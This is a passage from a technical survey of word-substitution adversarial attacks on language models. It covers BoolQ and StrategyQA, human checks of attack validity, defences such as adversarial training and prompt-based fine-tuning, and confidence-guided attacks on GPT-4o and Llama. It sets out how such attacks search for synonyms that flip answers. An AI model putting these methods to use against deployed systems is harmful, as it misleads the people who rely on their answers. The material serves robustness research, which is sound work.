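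Ivgi and Berant do not say whether the texts the students saw included failed attacks, and the correction to the model's robust accuracy depends on this. If every text had fooled the model, 7 to 14% of the flips are invalid, and discarding them would raise robust accuracy from 50.0% to between 52 and 55%. If the sample included failed attacks but all the invalid texts were among the successful ones, robust accuracy could rise to between 57 and 64%. These are rough estimates from a small sample. They also assume that the attack would have found no valid flip to replace each invalid one, so they err on the high side. Even 64% is 20 points below the model's clean accuracy, so RoBERTa-large does misread many passages after label-preserving changes.

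### People on TextFooler's successful attacks

Raman and colleagues ran a similar study on BoolQ alone, with looser substitution rules. They gave machine learning graduate students 250 inputs, 167 altered and 83 original, and told them to rely only on the passage. The altered inputs were all successful TextFooler attacks on one of their more robust models, a RoBERTa fine-tuned with a prompt and adversarial training.

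People matched the original answer on 85% of the unaltered texts and 74% of the altered ones. Their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%, counting "certain" as 100% and "somewhat certain" as 50%. They suspected tampering in 29% of the altered texts and 6% of the originals. Raman and colleagues write that people were "23% more likely" to find altered texts suspicious, but 23 is the difference in percentage points. People were almost five times as likely to suspect an altered text as an original.

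The same calculation suggests that about 16% of these flips are invalid if the altered passages support the opposite answer, or 31% if they support neither. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 81.7% to 54.0%. Without the invalid flips, accuracy under attack would be between 58% and 63%. The sample is again small, and with one judgement per text, the 11-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points.

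Raman and colleagues also report that in 47% of cases the altered text was either easy to detect or no longer had its original label. This is not the share of invalid attacks, because a reader can notice an odd synonym and still find the right answer, as in the Panama Canal passage. People also called 6% of the untouched texts altered and disagreed with the label on 15%, so between 15% and 21% of the originals would meet the same condition.

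People's scores fell by 11 points under TextFooler's rules and 5.5 under the stricter ones, as expected if the stricter filters work. But the margins of error overlap, and if Ivgi and Berant's sample included failed attacks, those account for part of the smaller drop. The 16 to 31% range also doesn't apply directly to the ordinary RoBERTa-base model that kept 28.2% accuracy under TextFooler. Attacking a model that is harder to fool may take more replacements, which makes damage to the passage more likely.

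### Do almost all attacks change the meaning?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) are much harsher, estimating in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96 to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT-base on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, so their figures do not cover question answering.

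In one study, crowdworkers judged single-word replacements made by four attacks. For each attack, they saw 100 short fragments, each with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Five workers rated each fragment, and a replacement counted as valid if its average reached 5, or "somewhat agree". The average was above 5 for 24% of TextFooler's replacements, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE did worst despite having the strictest sentence-similarity filter of the four, so high sentence similarity is poor evidence that a word has kept its meaning.

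Hauser and colleagues then worked out how many complete attacks were valid, on the condition that every replacement in the text had to be. If $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of valid replacements, the estimate is

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With TextFooler's $q = 0.24$, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over all attacks, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

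The 96 to 99% figure is an extrapolation, since nobody rated a complete altered text. The formula assumes that good and bad replacements are spread evenly over the texts. If the bad ones cluster in certain texts, more texts are entirely valid than the formula predicts. At the extreme, if each text had only good replacements or only bad ones, and the number of replacements were unrelated to their quality, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate of the share of valid attacks is, if anything, too high, because readers who see several changes at once are less likely to accept the altered text.

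The larger problem is that their criterion is stricter than label preservation. A news article about football is still about sport after several clumsy word replacements, and changing "100 years" to "100 centuries" in a passage about the Panama Canal does not change the answer to whether the canal is open. Many attacks that fail their test would still expose a real error by the classifier.

Their second line of evidence is more convincing. When they made TextFooler's sentence filter compare each new text with the original instead of the latest altered version, without changing the thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Stricter thresholds for both words and sentences lowered it further, to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp. Some of that further decrease comes from the attack having fewer texts to try, and the stricter thresholds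 also exclude some replacements that people accept.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is far more robust than research on attacks suggests. They are right that the reported attack success rates of 80 or 90% depend largely on loose rules, but models still make many errors under the tighter rules used by Ivgi and Berant. In their tests, BERT-base lost 52 points of accuracy on IMDB while people lost 2, and RoBERTa-large fell to 50.0% on BoolQ. Since stronger searches find errors that TextFooler misses, a low success rate for TextFooler under strict thresholds cannot establish that a model is robust.

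### Edits that change the answer

Researchers have also edited BoolQ questions to change the correct answer, then checked whether the model's answer changes too. People write the edited questions and label them, so these tests do not depend on the old label still being correct.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, collected such edits in contrast sets, one for each original example. For BoolQ, one researcher wrote 339 edited questions in 70 sets, keeping the passages the same, and another checked them, without consulting a model. In one passage, the baseball and football player Deion Sanders takes part in the 1992 World Series. The question whether he ever *won* a World Series has the answer "no" in the dataset, and changing *won* to *played in* makes the answer "yes". Another edit changes "Does the president live in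 the White House?" to "Did George Washington live in the White House?", which makes the answer "no" because the passage's list of residents starts with John Adams.

RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.1% on ordinary questions and 71.1% on the edited ones. It answered every question correctly, including the original, in 59.0% of the sets.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, built a larger collection of 17,323 questions in about 4,000 groups. Crowdworkers tried to reverse the answer by adding or removing at most four words. For example, they changed a question about whether *Da Vinci's Demons* would have a season 4 to "Was there a season 3" and "Will there be no season 4", which both change the answer from "no" to "yes". Other workers then answered the new questions, and Khashabi and colleagues discarded any that these workers disagreed on or that could not be answered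 from the passage.

A RoBERTa model trained on the original BoolQ scored 68.7% on these questions, 17.4 points below its 86.1% on ordinary ones. People scored 89.4%, against 89.0% on ordinary BoolQ, so the edits did not make the questions harder for them. The gap between people and the model is probably somewhat inflated, because the human score is a majority vote of five workers on questions that had already passed an agreement check, and because the crowdworkers aimed for questions on which a trained RoBERTa had low confidence. Gardner and colleagues used no such guidance and still found a 15-point drop, so the guidance cannot explain most of the effect. They did not test people on their BoolQ questions, but on four other datasets people lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points.

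Both drops come partly from a change in the balance of yes and no answers. "Yes" is correct for 62% of ordinary BoolQ questions, so a model gains accuracy by choosing it when in doubt. In the two edited collections, the more common answer is correct only 50.7% and 53.2% of the time, so favoring it helps much less.

The size of the RoBERTa model is also unclear. Gardner and colleagues list the base version, but Khashabi and colleagues describe RoBERTa-large and report the same two scores, 86.1% and 71.1%. The large version seems more likely, because other studies that used ordinary BoolQ questions got 80.6% from the base model and 84.5% from the large one.

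### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

RoBERTa changes its answer when a synonym replaces a word, but often keeps it when "won" becomes "played". A model would do both if its answers depended on words that usually accompany "yes" or "no" in the training data instead of on the words that decide the question.

In an invented example, the question is whether the museum is open on Sundays, and the passage is "The museum regularly welcomes visitors throughout the entire week". A crude model gives 1 point for "regularly" and 2 each for "welcomes" and "entire", and answers "yes" at 4 points or more. The passage scores 5, so the model correctly answers "yes".

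- If "greets" replaces "welcomes" and is worth only half a point, the total falls to 3.5. The model switches to "no", although the correct answer is still "yes".
- If "closed" replaces "open" in the question, the correct answer becomes "no". The passage still scores 5, so the model still answers "yes".

Hauser and colleagues found signs that BERT behaves somewhat like a model that adds up a score for each word, though neither BERT nor RoBERTa is that simple. On AG News, the words TextFooler removed occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, and the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. The removed words were most typical of the article's correct topic 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the inserted words. The attack therefore tends to replace common words typical of the correct topic with rare words more typical of other topics. Such replacements would also fool a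 model that ignored word order.

The evidence for oversensitivity and insensitivity on BoolQ comes from different experiments. Ivgi and Berant altered passages, while Gardner and colleagues and Khashabi and colleagues altered questions, and none of them ran both tests on the same model. The edited questions also don't measure insensitivity alone, because some of Khashabi and colleagues' edits left the answer unchanged, and a model that gets one of those wrong may be too sensitive.

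Still, the two kinds of test are useful checks on each other. No word-substitution attack can flip a model that always answers "yes", but that model gets only about half of the edited questions right. If a new training method raises robust accuracy only by making the model less responsive to its input, accuracy on edited questions should fall.

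## What changes in training do to robustness

Testing a defence can also help explain why a model was weak. If training on extra synonyms makes a model more robust, its earlier training data probably had too little varied wording. If removing the classification head makes it more robust, part of the weakness came from fine-tuning rather than from the pretrained network. Ivgi and Berant tried training with extra synonyms on BoolQ, and Raman and colleagues changed the head.

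### Training on altered words

Random augmentation adds copies of training examples with synonyms substituted, chosen without search. For each training example, Ivgi and Berant randomly sampled up to 12 texts from its attack space, labelled them with the original answer, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the originals and copies together. In the invented museum example, a copy might read "The museum regularly greets visitors throughout the whole week", with the answer "yes".

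Offline adversarial augmentation uses an attack to choose the texts:

1. Fine-tune a model in the ordinary way.
2. Attack every training example once, and label the most misleading text found with the original answer.
3. Fine-tune a new model on the originals and the attacked texts.

Attacked texts are built around the weaknesses of the model they were generated against, which a model trained on them later may not share. Online augmentation avoids this by attacking the model while it trains. Half of each batch is unaltered examples, and the other half is texts that the attack has just found against the current model. Ivgi and Berant allowed 1,000 queries per attack, so three rounds through BoolQ's 9,400 training questions can take 28 million extra forward passes.

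### Training on altered vectors

FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2020, changes the vectors that represent the input tokens and leaves the words alone. Let $e(x)$ be the vectors for an input $x$ and $L$ the model's loss. The method looks for a small shift $\delta$ that makes

$$L(e(x) + \delta,\; y)$$

large, then adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small there. It starts from a small random shift and moves it several times in the direction that raises the loss. Each of these steps also yields a gradient for the model's weights. FreeLB adds these gradients up and updates the weights once at the end. Ivgi and Berant used four steps on BoolQ.

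Raman and colleagues used a cheaper version with a single step. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vectors, the usual form of such a step is

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2},$$

with $\epsilon = 1$ in their tests. The shifted vectors usually correspond to no actual words, so neither method needs a synonym list.

### Robustness and training time

The table gives Ivgi and Berant's results for RoBERTa-large on BoolQ. Robust accuracy is measured under best-first search and TextFooler combined, and training time is relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

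| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 50.0% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 85.5% | 55.8% | 3.9× |
| 1 random text per example | 85.6% | 52.2% | 2.1× |
| 4 random texts per example | 85.5% | 58.4% | 5.1× |
| 12 random texts per example | 85.8% | 63.0% | 13.2× |
| Offline, TextFooler | 86.5% | 61.5% | 8.6× |
| Offline, best-first search | 85.8% | 62.3% | 63.2× |
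| Online, TextFooler | 86.0% | 65.3% | 28.1× |
| Online, best-first search | 86.5% | 68.7% | 215.9× |

Online best-first training recovers 18.7 of the 34.5 points that the undefended model loses under attack, but it takes more than 200 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Online training with TextFooler comes within 3.4 points of that result in about an eighth of the time. The exact gap is uncertain because each online method was trained only once, and repeated runs of the faster methods typically varied by one or two points.

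Training on twelve random texts per example works as well as offline best-first search and takes about a fifth of the time. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of offline augmentation "seems misguided", but this is too sweeping for BoolQ. A single best-first text per example adds 12.3 points and a single random text adds 2.2, so the attacked texts are much more useful individually but take too much computation to find. TextFooler finds its texts quickly on BoolQ because the search stops early. Offline training on them reaches 61.5% robust accuracy with 8.6 times the computation of ordinary training, while eight random texts per example reach 61.3% with 9.3 times. Their conclusion holds up much better on long film reviews, where offline TextFooler gave 49.0% robust accuracy with 56 times the computation and eight random texts gave 60.9% with 8 times.

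Training on random texts removes over a third of the model's losses, even though nobody chose those texts to mislead it. Part of the weakness therefore seems to be unfamiliarity with the substitute words. This fits Hauser and colleagues' finding that attacks on news classifiers tend to insert words that are rare in the training data.

Robust accuracy could also rise because a model has learned to ignore words that matter. All these methods keep the original label, so they can teach this whenever a substitution changes the correct answer. Clean accuracy rose slightly with every method in the table, which makes a general loss of sensitivity to wording unlikely. A more direct check would use the edited questions whose correct answers change, but neither Ivgi and Berant nor Raman and colleagues tested their defended models on any.

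### Attacks that the model did not train on

A model trained against one search method might learn to resist only that method. Ivgi and Berant tested for this by attacking each BoolQ model in four ways, including the genetic attack, which they had not used to train any of the models.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Online best-first training |
|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 50.2% | 69.0% |
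| Genetic attack | 52.0% | 70.3% |
| Random sampling | 62.1% | 75.1% |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 76.1% |

This model's gain against the genetic attack is almost as large as its gain against best-first search, and it had the highest robust accuracy under all four attacks, so its improvement is not specific to one search method.

However, all four attacks and the training texts take their replacements from the same filtered synonym dictionary, under the same 10% limit, so the model is trained on the same words that the test will use. A real attacker could pick a synonym from outside the dictionary, and these results don't show how the model would respond. Ivgi and Berant leave tests in other attack spaces to future work.

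They also tried online training with random sampling, at 1,000 texts per example, but their BoolQ results for it are inconsistent. They report 66.0% robust accuracy when best-first search and TextFooler both attack, but 60.1% under best-first search alone. Adding an attack cannot raise robust accuracy for the same model and questions, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different training run. Their claim that this method comes close to online best-first training is therefore doubtful on BoolQ. The method also takes 280 times as long as ordinary training, longer than any other they tried.

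### Answering by filling in a word

Prompt-based fine-tuning removes the classification head and uses the word-prediction layer that the model already has from pretraining. Raman and colleagues turned each BoolQ example into a fill-in-the-blank task:

1. Add a template with a masked word to the question and passage. They used four: "Answer to the question is ___", "I think ___", "The answer is ___", and the blank alone. The first two go before the input and the others after it.
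2. Run the model on each version and read off its scores for "true" and "false" at the blank.
3. Average each word's score over the four templates, and answer with the higher one.

Training updates all the model's weights on the full training set, as in conventional fine-tuning. GPT-2 can't use words that come after the blank, so its templates all go at the end of the input and it predicts the next word.

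The table shows robust accuracy under TextFooler on BoolQ, with clean accuracy in brackets. All values are percentages.

| Training | RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 28.2 (80.6) | 21.8 (71.1) | 20.2 (61.0) |
| Conventional, single-step adversarial | 39.0 (78.9) | 29.8 (71.0) | 22.0 (60.5) |
| Prompt-based | 42.9 (82.0) | 31.1 (71.4) | 28.7 (72.5) |
| Prompt-based, single-step adversarial | 52.2 (81.1) | 43.1 (71.3) | 30.1 (71.8) |

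For RoBERTa, the prompt alone helps more than single-step adversarial training or FreeLB++, a stronger, ten-step version of FreeLB, which reached 37.2%. Combining the prompt with adversarial training lowers TextFooler's success rate from 65% to 36%. The four methods rank in the same order for both RoBERTa and BERT under TextBugger, BERT-Attack and misspellings. The misspelling result is the most reassuring because neither kind of training includes misspelled words.

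The gains from adversarial training and the prompt hardly overlap. On RoBERTa, adversarial training adds 10.8 points, the prompt adds 14.7, and together they add 24.0, close to the sum. The combined gain is also close to the sum on GPT-2 and exceeds it on BERT. This suggests that the prompt and adversarial training address different weaknesses. The size of the gain from adversarial training is less certain, because Raman and colleagues chose the best version of each adversarially trained baseline by its accuracy under attack, but chose the conventional models by clean accuracy.

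GPT-2's robust accuracy rises by 8.5 points, partly because the model answers more questions correctly without an attack. If TextFooler had flipped the same share of correct answers as before, the rise in clean accuracy from 61.0% to 72.5% would have brought robust accuracy to 24.0%, a gain of 3.8 points. The other 4.7 points come from a lower attack success rate. On news topics, where GPT-2's clean accuracy barely changes, the prompt raises its robust accuracy from 27.6% to 31.4%, but single-step adversarial training raises it to 39.6%, so the prompt is not the better defence for every model and task.

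The method requires little computation, though. Raman and colleagues report that training takes twice as much as conventional fine-tuning. Using four templates also made each answer about 50% slower in their timing test on film reviews.

### Why does the prompt help?

Raman and colleagues tested three explanations: that the new head's random starting weights hurt robustness, that filling in blanks helps because it resembles pretraining, and that words like "true" and "false" carry useful meaning.

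Training the large, randomly initialized layer in RoBERTa's conventional head may distort what the network learned in pretraining, as other researchers had found with image models. To test this, Raman and colleagues built several versions of RoBERTa-base with fewer randomly initialized weights. For two of them, they first trained only the final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network.

| Version | New random weights | Accuracy under TextFooler |
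|---|---|---|
| Conventional two-layer head | about 591,000 | 28.2% |
| Large layer kept, final layer fitted first | about 590,000 | 33.9% |
| Large layer removed | 1,536 | 37.4% |
| Large layer removed, final layer fitted first | 0 | 37.5% |
| Word-prediction layer applied to the classification token | 0 | 36.5% |
| Prompt, one template | 0 | 35.9 to 38.5% |
| Prompt, four templates | 0 | 42.9% |

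Removing the large layer adds 9.2 points. Removing the last 1,536 random weights adds nothing measurable, so a small random head seems harmless. The large layer therefore makes RoBERTa easier to fool, but the reason may be the depth it adds to the head rather than its random weights. Initializing a layer of the same size to pass its input through unchanged would separate the two effects.

The evidence for the second explanation comes from a RoBERTa network without pretraining. On BoolQ under TextFooler, it scored 11.7% with a prompt and 14.8% with a conventional head, so the prompt no longer helped. Raman and colleagues take this as a sign that the match with pretraining is crucial. But the advantage should vanish under either explanation, because without pretraining the word-prediction layer is also random and there is no earlier learning for a random head to distort.

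The table includes a better comparison, a version that applies the word-prediction layer to the classification token. It has no random weights and fills in no blank, yet it does as well as a prompt with one template. On BoolQ, filling in a blank therefore has no visible benefit once the large layer is gone. Raman and colleagues point out that their prompted models still beat the version with the small head, but those models average four templates. A typical single template gives about 37%, and averaging four raises this to 42.9%. Averaging makes the attack harder because an altered passage has to mislead the model in four slightly different settings at once. They did not try the same averaging with a conventional head.

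The third explanation clearly fails. Accuracy under TextFooler was 42.1% when "jack" and "john" replaced "true" and "false", within a point of the original. Unused vocabulary entries, which had no meaning, gave 41.2%. Fine-tuning can evidently attach an answer to almost any word. The template's wording matters just as little, since "Ruby emerald ___" reached 36.8%, in line with the sensible templates.

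BERT's conventional head has no such large layer, yet the prompt still raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 9.3 points. Averaging may explain much of that gain, and the rest could be noise, since BERT's accuracy without the prompt varied widely between runs. Batch size is another possible explanation for the gains in both models. The prompted models trained in batches of 8 and the conventional ones in batches of 32, with the same learning rate, so the prompted models received four times as many updates per pass through the data. Training a conventional model in batches of 8 would show whether this matters.

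### Why 68.7% does not beat 52.2%

Ivgi and Berant's best model kept 68.7% accuracy under attack, and Raman and colleagues' best kept 52.2%. The models, searches and substitution rules all differ, so these scores don't show that online augmentation is the better defence. Even the undefended scores, 50.0% and 28.2%, aren't comparable. Ivgi and Berant's training texts also came from the dictionary used in the test, an advantage that the shifted vectors and prompts didn't have.

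Comparing the gains, 18.7 and 24.0 points, does not solve the problem, because the same improvement in a model can raise its score by different amounts under different rules. The results for FreeLB, which gained 5.8 points in one study, and its successor, which gained 9.0 in the other, don't provide a common basis for comparison either. The two versions differ in their number of steps, and everything else about the tests differs as well. A fair ranking would need one model, one search, and a synonym list that none of the defences had trained on.

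### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified robustness methods prove that no text in the attack space can change the model's answer, rather than searching for one that does. The best-known method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the vectors of each word and all its synonyms, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for "yes" is above the highest possible score for "no", no combination of synonyms can change the answer from "yes".

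The ranges this method computes are too wide. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes $x - x$. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two terms as independent and allows anything from $-1$ to 1. In a transformer, every layer mixes each token's vector with the others, which combines the same quantities again and widens the ranges further. The ranges for "yes" and "no" can then overlap even if no real substitution would flip the answer. Ivgi and Berant left certified methods out of their tests for this reason.

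Two recent papers limit the model's sensitivity during training instead. Neither tested BoolQ or any other question answering. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a growth bound matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is a ceiling on how fast output $i$ can change with input number $j$. If an attack shifts the inputs by $\delta$, output $F_i$ can change by at most

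$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

Adding the sum of all entries of $M$ to the training loss lowers the ceilings. On IMDB, this raised a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 0.2% to 76.8% without lowering its clean accuracy. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call "certified robust accuracy" is, in their results, accuracy under a particle swarm attack. One attack's failure doesn't prove that every other attack would fail, so 84.3% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, like other accuracies measured under attack.

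They also report that a defended model using BERT kept 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for an undefended BERT. The formulas for $M$ cover LSTMs, convolutional networks and a state-space model called S4, but no transformer. BERT only supplies the vectors that these networks read. The method doesn't limit how much a replaced word can change those vectors, so the 90.6% is a measured result with no guarantee for BERT.

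*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a penalty on curvature, which measures how quickly the sensitivity changes. The paper derives the penalty for LSTMs and convolutional networks and tests it on the same two datasets, IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. For any given model, the new bound is the old one plus a term that is never negative, so although the paper describes the resulting guarantee as tighter, any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training.

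Bouri and colleagues' main result is 90.7% "certified" accuracy for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points above the 2025 method. This is again accuracy under a particle swarm attack, counting only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model's clean accuracy is 63.3%, so it classifies about 57% of all examples correctly under attack. The 2025 method's 67.3% appears to count all examples, in which case the 2025 method is about 10 points ahead.

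## Tests of large GPT-style models that answer from a prompt

Users of large models such as GPT-4o usually get yes/no answers by prompting the model, without fine-tuning it on BoolQ. The prompt contains an instruction, a question and sometimes a passage, and the model generates text that contains the answer. No published test appears to have searched for harmful word substitutions in BoolQ against a model used this way. The closest evidence comes from tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require background knowledge and several unstated reasoning steps. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva et al., 2021) introduced the dataset. The tests attack the question because StrategyQA has no passage.

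### Text-only answers and the wording of the instruction

Many commercial models return only text, without the probabilities that TextFooler and best-first search rely on. An attacker can instead use only the model's answers to guide the search, or ask the model how confident it is.

Attackers can also target the instruction, and its wording affects accuracy even without an attack. *The language of prompting* (2023) compared instructions with different grammar on BoolQ. Meta's LLaMA-30B averaged 72.0% when the instruction was a statement, 67.8% when it was a question and 64.6% when it was a command. OPT-30B, an older Meta model, did worst with statements, at 54.4%, and scored about 60% with the other two forms. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students. Three families of models trained to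 follow instructions did consistently worse with unfamiliar wordings than with those from their training. Clean and robust accuracy therefore depend on both the model and the prompt.

### Answering without the passage

BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, so a large model may have learned many of the answers in pretraining. A model that has memorized that the San Jose Sharks have never won a Stanley Cup can answer "no" however an attack changes the passage. High robust accuracy could therefore result from good reading comprehension or from barely using the passage. Memorization can also hide invalid replacements, which change the correct answer. If an attack made the passage state that the Sharks had won, the passage would support "yes", but a model that still answered "no" from memory would count as robust.

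Answering without the passage was a minor problem for the older models, since a BERT-large trained on BoolQ's questions alone scored only about two points above a model that always answers "yes". For a larger model, researchers could first ask each question without its passage, then attack only the questions that the model gets right with the passage and wrong without it. This would discard some questions that the model had only guessed right, but the model probably used the passage to answer the rest correctly.

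### Using stated confidence to guide an attack

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) introduces CEAttack, a word-substitution attack that needs only the model's text output. On StrategyQA, it prompts the model for six guesses at the answer, then for a confidence level for each, from "lowest" (1 point) to "highest" (5 points). The estimated probability of an answer is roughly its share of the points. If four guesses are "yes" with high confidence (4 points each) and two are "no" with medium confidence (3 each), "yes" gets 16 of 22 points, or about 0.7. If a synonym then turns one "yes" guess into a medium-confidence "no", the share drops to 12 of 21, or 0.57. The answer is still "yes", but the lower share indicates that the synonym helps the attack.

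CEAttack picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler. It keeps a replacement if the estimated probability falls and sentence similarity stays above 0.84. The table compares it with SSPAttack, an earlier method that uses only the model's answer. SSPAttack replaces many words at once until the answer flips, then restores as many of the original words as it can.

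| Model | Attack | Examples | Clean | Under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SSPAttack | 500 | 60.2% | 42.3% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | CEAttack | 500 | 60.2% | 32.7% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | SSPAttack | 500 | 59.9% | 41.1% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | CEAttack | 500 | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | SSPAttack | not stated | 65% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | CEAttack | not stated | 64% | 45% | 30% |
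| GPT-4o | CEAttack, larger search | not stated | 68% | 43% | 37% |

The scores for GPT-4o are all whole numbers, which suggests it was tested on 100 examples. The attack on it also had more synonyms to choose from, 20 per word. In a separate test with 20 synonyms per word, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, an attack success rate of 60%, so GPT-4o was clearly harder to fool. Formento and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's larger scale, but the two models also differ in training.

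Clean accuracy of 60% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that could reliably answer 20% of the questions and guessed on the rest would also score about 60%, and two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Guesses are easy to flip, so the attack success rates against Llama and Mistral may mostly reflect missing knowledge.

Asking for six guesses also changes the system under attack. When Formento and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B for a single guess and a numerical confidence, clean accuracy was 65.0%, accuracy under attack was 48.2% and the attack's success rate fell to 26%. They think the single number gives the attack a weaker signal. The model may also be more stable when it gives one answer than when its answer is computed from six weighted guesses.

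Formento and colleagues count a flip as successful if the altered text passes the similarity filter, so some flips may be invalid. In one film review, CEAttack replaced the name "Schaeffer" with "Colson", which does not affect whether the review is positive. Replacing a name in a StrategyQA question could change whom the question is about.

### TextFooler and TextBugger with stated confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) adapts TextFooler and TextBugger to models that give a confidence percentage with their answer. The attacks use this percentage instead of the model's probabilities to rank the words and choose replacements, and they stop if the answer changes.

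The TextFooler version replaces words with WordNet synonyms that have the same part of speech. The TextBugger version also misspells words. Another attack introduces random typing errors, and a fourth randomly replaces, swaps or deletes words. All altered texts must keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

Obadinma and Zhu tested 200 questions from each of their three main datasets. Only StrategyQA has two possible answers; the other two datasets, on medical exams and common misconceptions, offer four choices. The main results give the percentages of originally right and originally wrong answers that changed, not accuracy. But accuracy on StrategyQA can be calculated for each of the three prompts below, because only one split of the 200 questions into originally right and originally wrong answers fits the percentages. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

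| What the prompt asks for | Clean | TextFooler version | TextBugger version | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 65.0% | 48.5% | 41.0% | 18.5% |
| Reasoning first, then answer and confidence | 54.0% | 45.5% | 39.0% | 28.5% |
| Confidence for every step, then answer | 72.0% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 65.0% |

Every row uses the same model and questions, but clean accuracy varies by 18 points and accuracy under typing errors varies by 46 points. By the same kind of calculation, GPT-3.5's accuracy drops from 73.5% to 68.5% on the TextFooler version when the prompt asks for reasoning first.

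With these three prompts, the TextFooler version changed 16 to 25% of Llama's right answers and 47 to 64% of its wrong ones. This difference suggests that many of the changes happened where the model was already unsure, as Obadinma and Zhu also conclude from their analysis of confidence. If the attacks succeeded mainly by damaging the questions, right and wrong answers should change about equally often.

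Formento and colleagues also tested a fourth prompt, which samples three answers and takes the most common one. With this prompt, the TextFooler version of the attack changed 46% of Llama's correct answers on StrategyQA. Sampling complicates this result because the answer can change between runs even if the text does not. If that happened 5% of the time, an attack that ran the model 20 times and stopped at the first change would appear to succeed on $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$ of questions without altering a word. In their main tests, they largely avoided this problem by setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, close to zero.

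A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide for an attack searching for words to change. Obadinma and Zhu removed words one after another, starting with the most important. Answers changed increasingly often, but average confidence changed by less than 15% even when most of the question was gone. An attack guided by confidence may therefore miss words that affect the answer, so its failure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

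The paper's headline figure is 100%, the largest share of originally correct answers that an attack changed. In one case that reached 100%, the percentages imply that Llama-3-8B answered only seven of 200 questions about misconceptions correctly before the attack. Random guessing among four options would get about 50 right, so the prompt or the extraction of answers had probably failed.

Averaged over all three datasets, the TextBugger version changed 25.0% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 13.0% of Llama-3-70B's. Random replacing, swapping and deleting affected Llama more, changing 26.6% of its correct answers and 13.3% of GPT-4o's.

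Obadinma and Zhu also attacked the instruction while leaving the question unchanged. The TextFooler version changed 21.8% of correct answers, averaged over datasets and models. These changes are easier to interpret than those caused by altering the question, because the correct answer stays the same. Some may still be formatting failures, since the altered instruction also tells the model how to write its answer, and a response without a readable answer counts as "none of the above". Obadinma and Zhu describe such responses as rare.

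### Adaptive attacks and fixed lists

CEAttack and the confidence-based versions of TextFooler and TextBugger are adaptive, meaning that they search for any alteration that misleads the model under test. Many other studies of large models use texts altered in advance or at random, so they test only those particular alterations. When Formento and colleagues increased the number of synonyms per word from 1 to 50, CEAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA rose from 13% to 62%. A test with one prepared synonym per word would have missed most of the successful attacks found with 50.

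Obadinma and Zhu found a similar contrast for stated confidence. Altered film reviews from AdvGLUE, a fixed collection built to mislead a range of language models, lowered it by at most 5%, while their own attacks lowered it by up to 30%. The datasets differ, so the search does not explain all of this gap. The AdvGLUE reviews also reduced accuracy, so a model's answers can change even when its stated confidence barely does.

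*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) applied BERT-based word replacement to legal exam questions for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A text-augmentation library generated the replacements without searching for ones that made Gemini fail. Performance fell significantly, especially on open-ended questions. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) replaced every word in school mathematics questions with a synonym regardless of context, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 10 to 12 points. Neither test searched for the worst case, so both can understate how easily an attacker could cause an error. They can also overstate ordinary errors, because some replacements may have changed a question's meaning.

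An advantage of fixed lists is that people can check every text once and reuse it for many models. Khashabi and colleagues did this with the 339 edited BoolQ questions that Gardner and colleagues had published, but those questions do not test resistance to synonyms.

### A zero success rate from seven attacks

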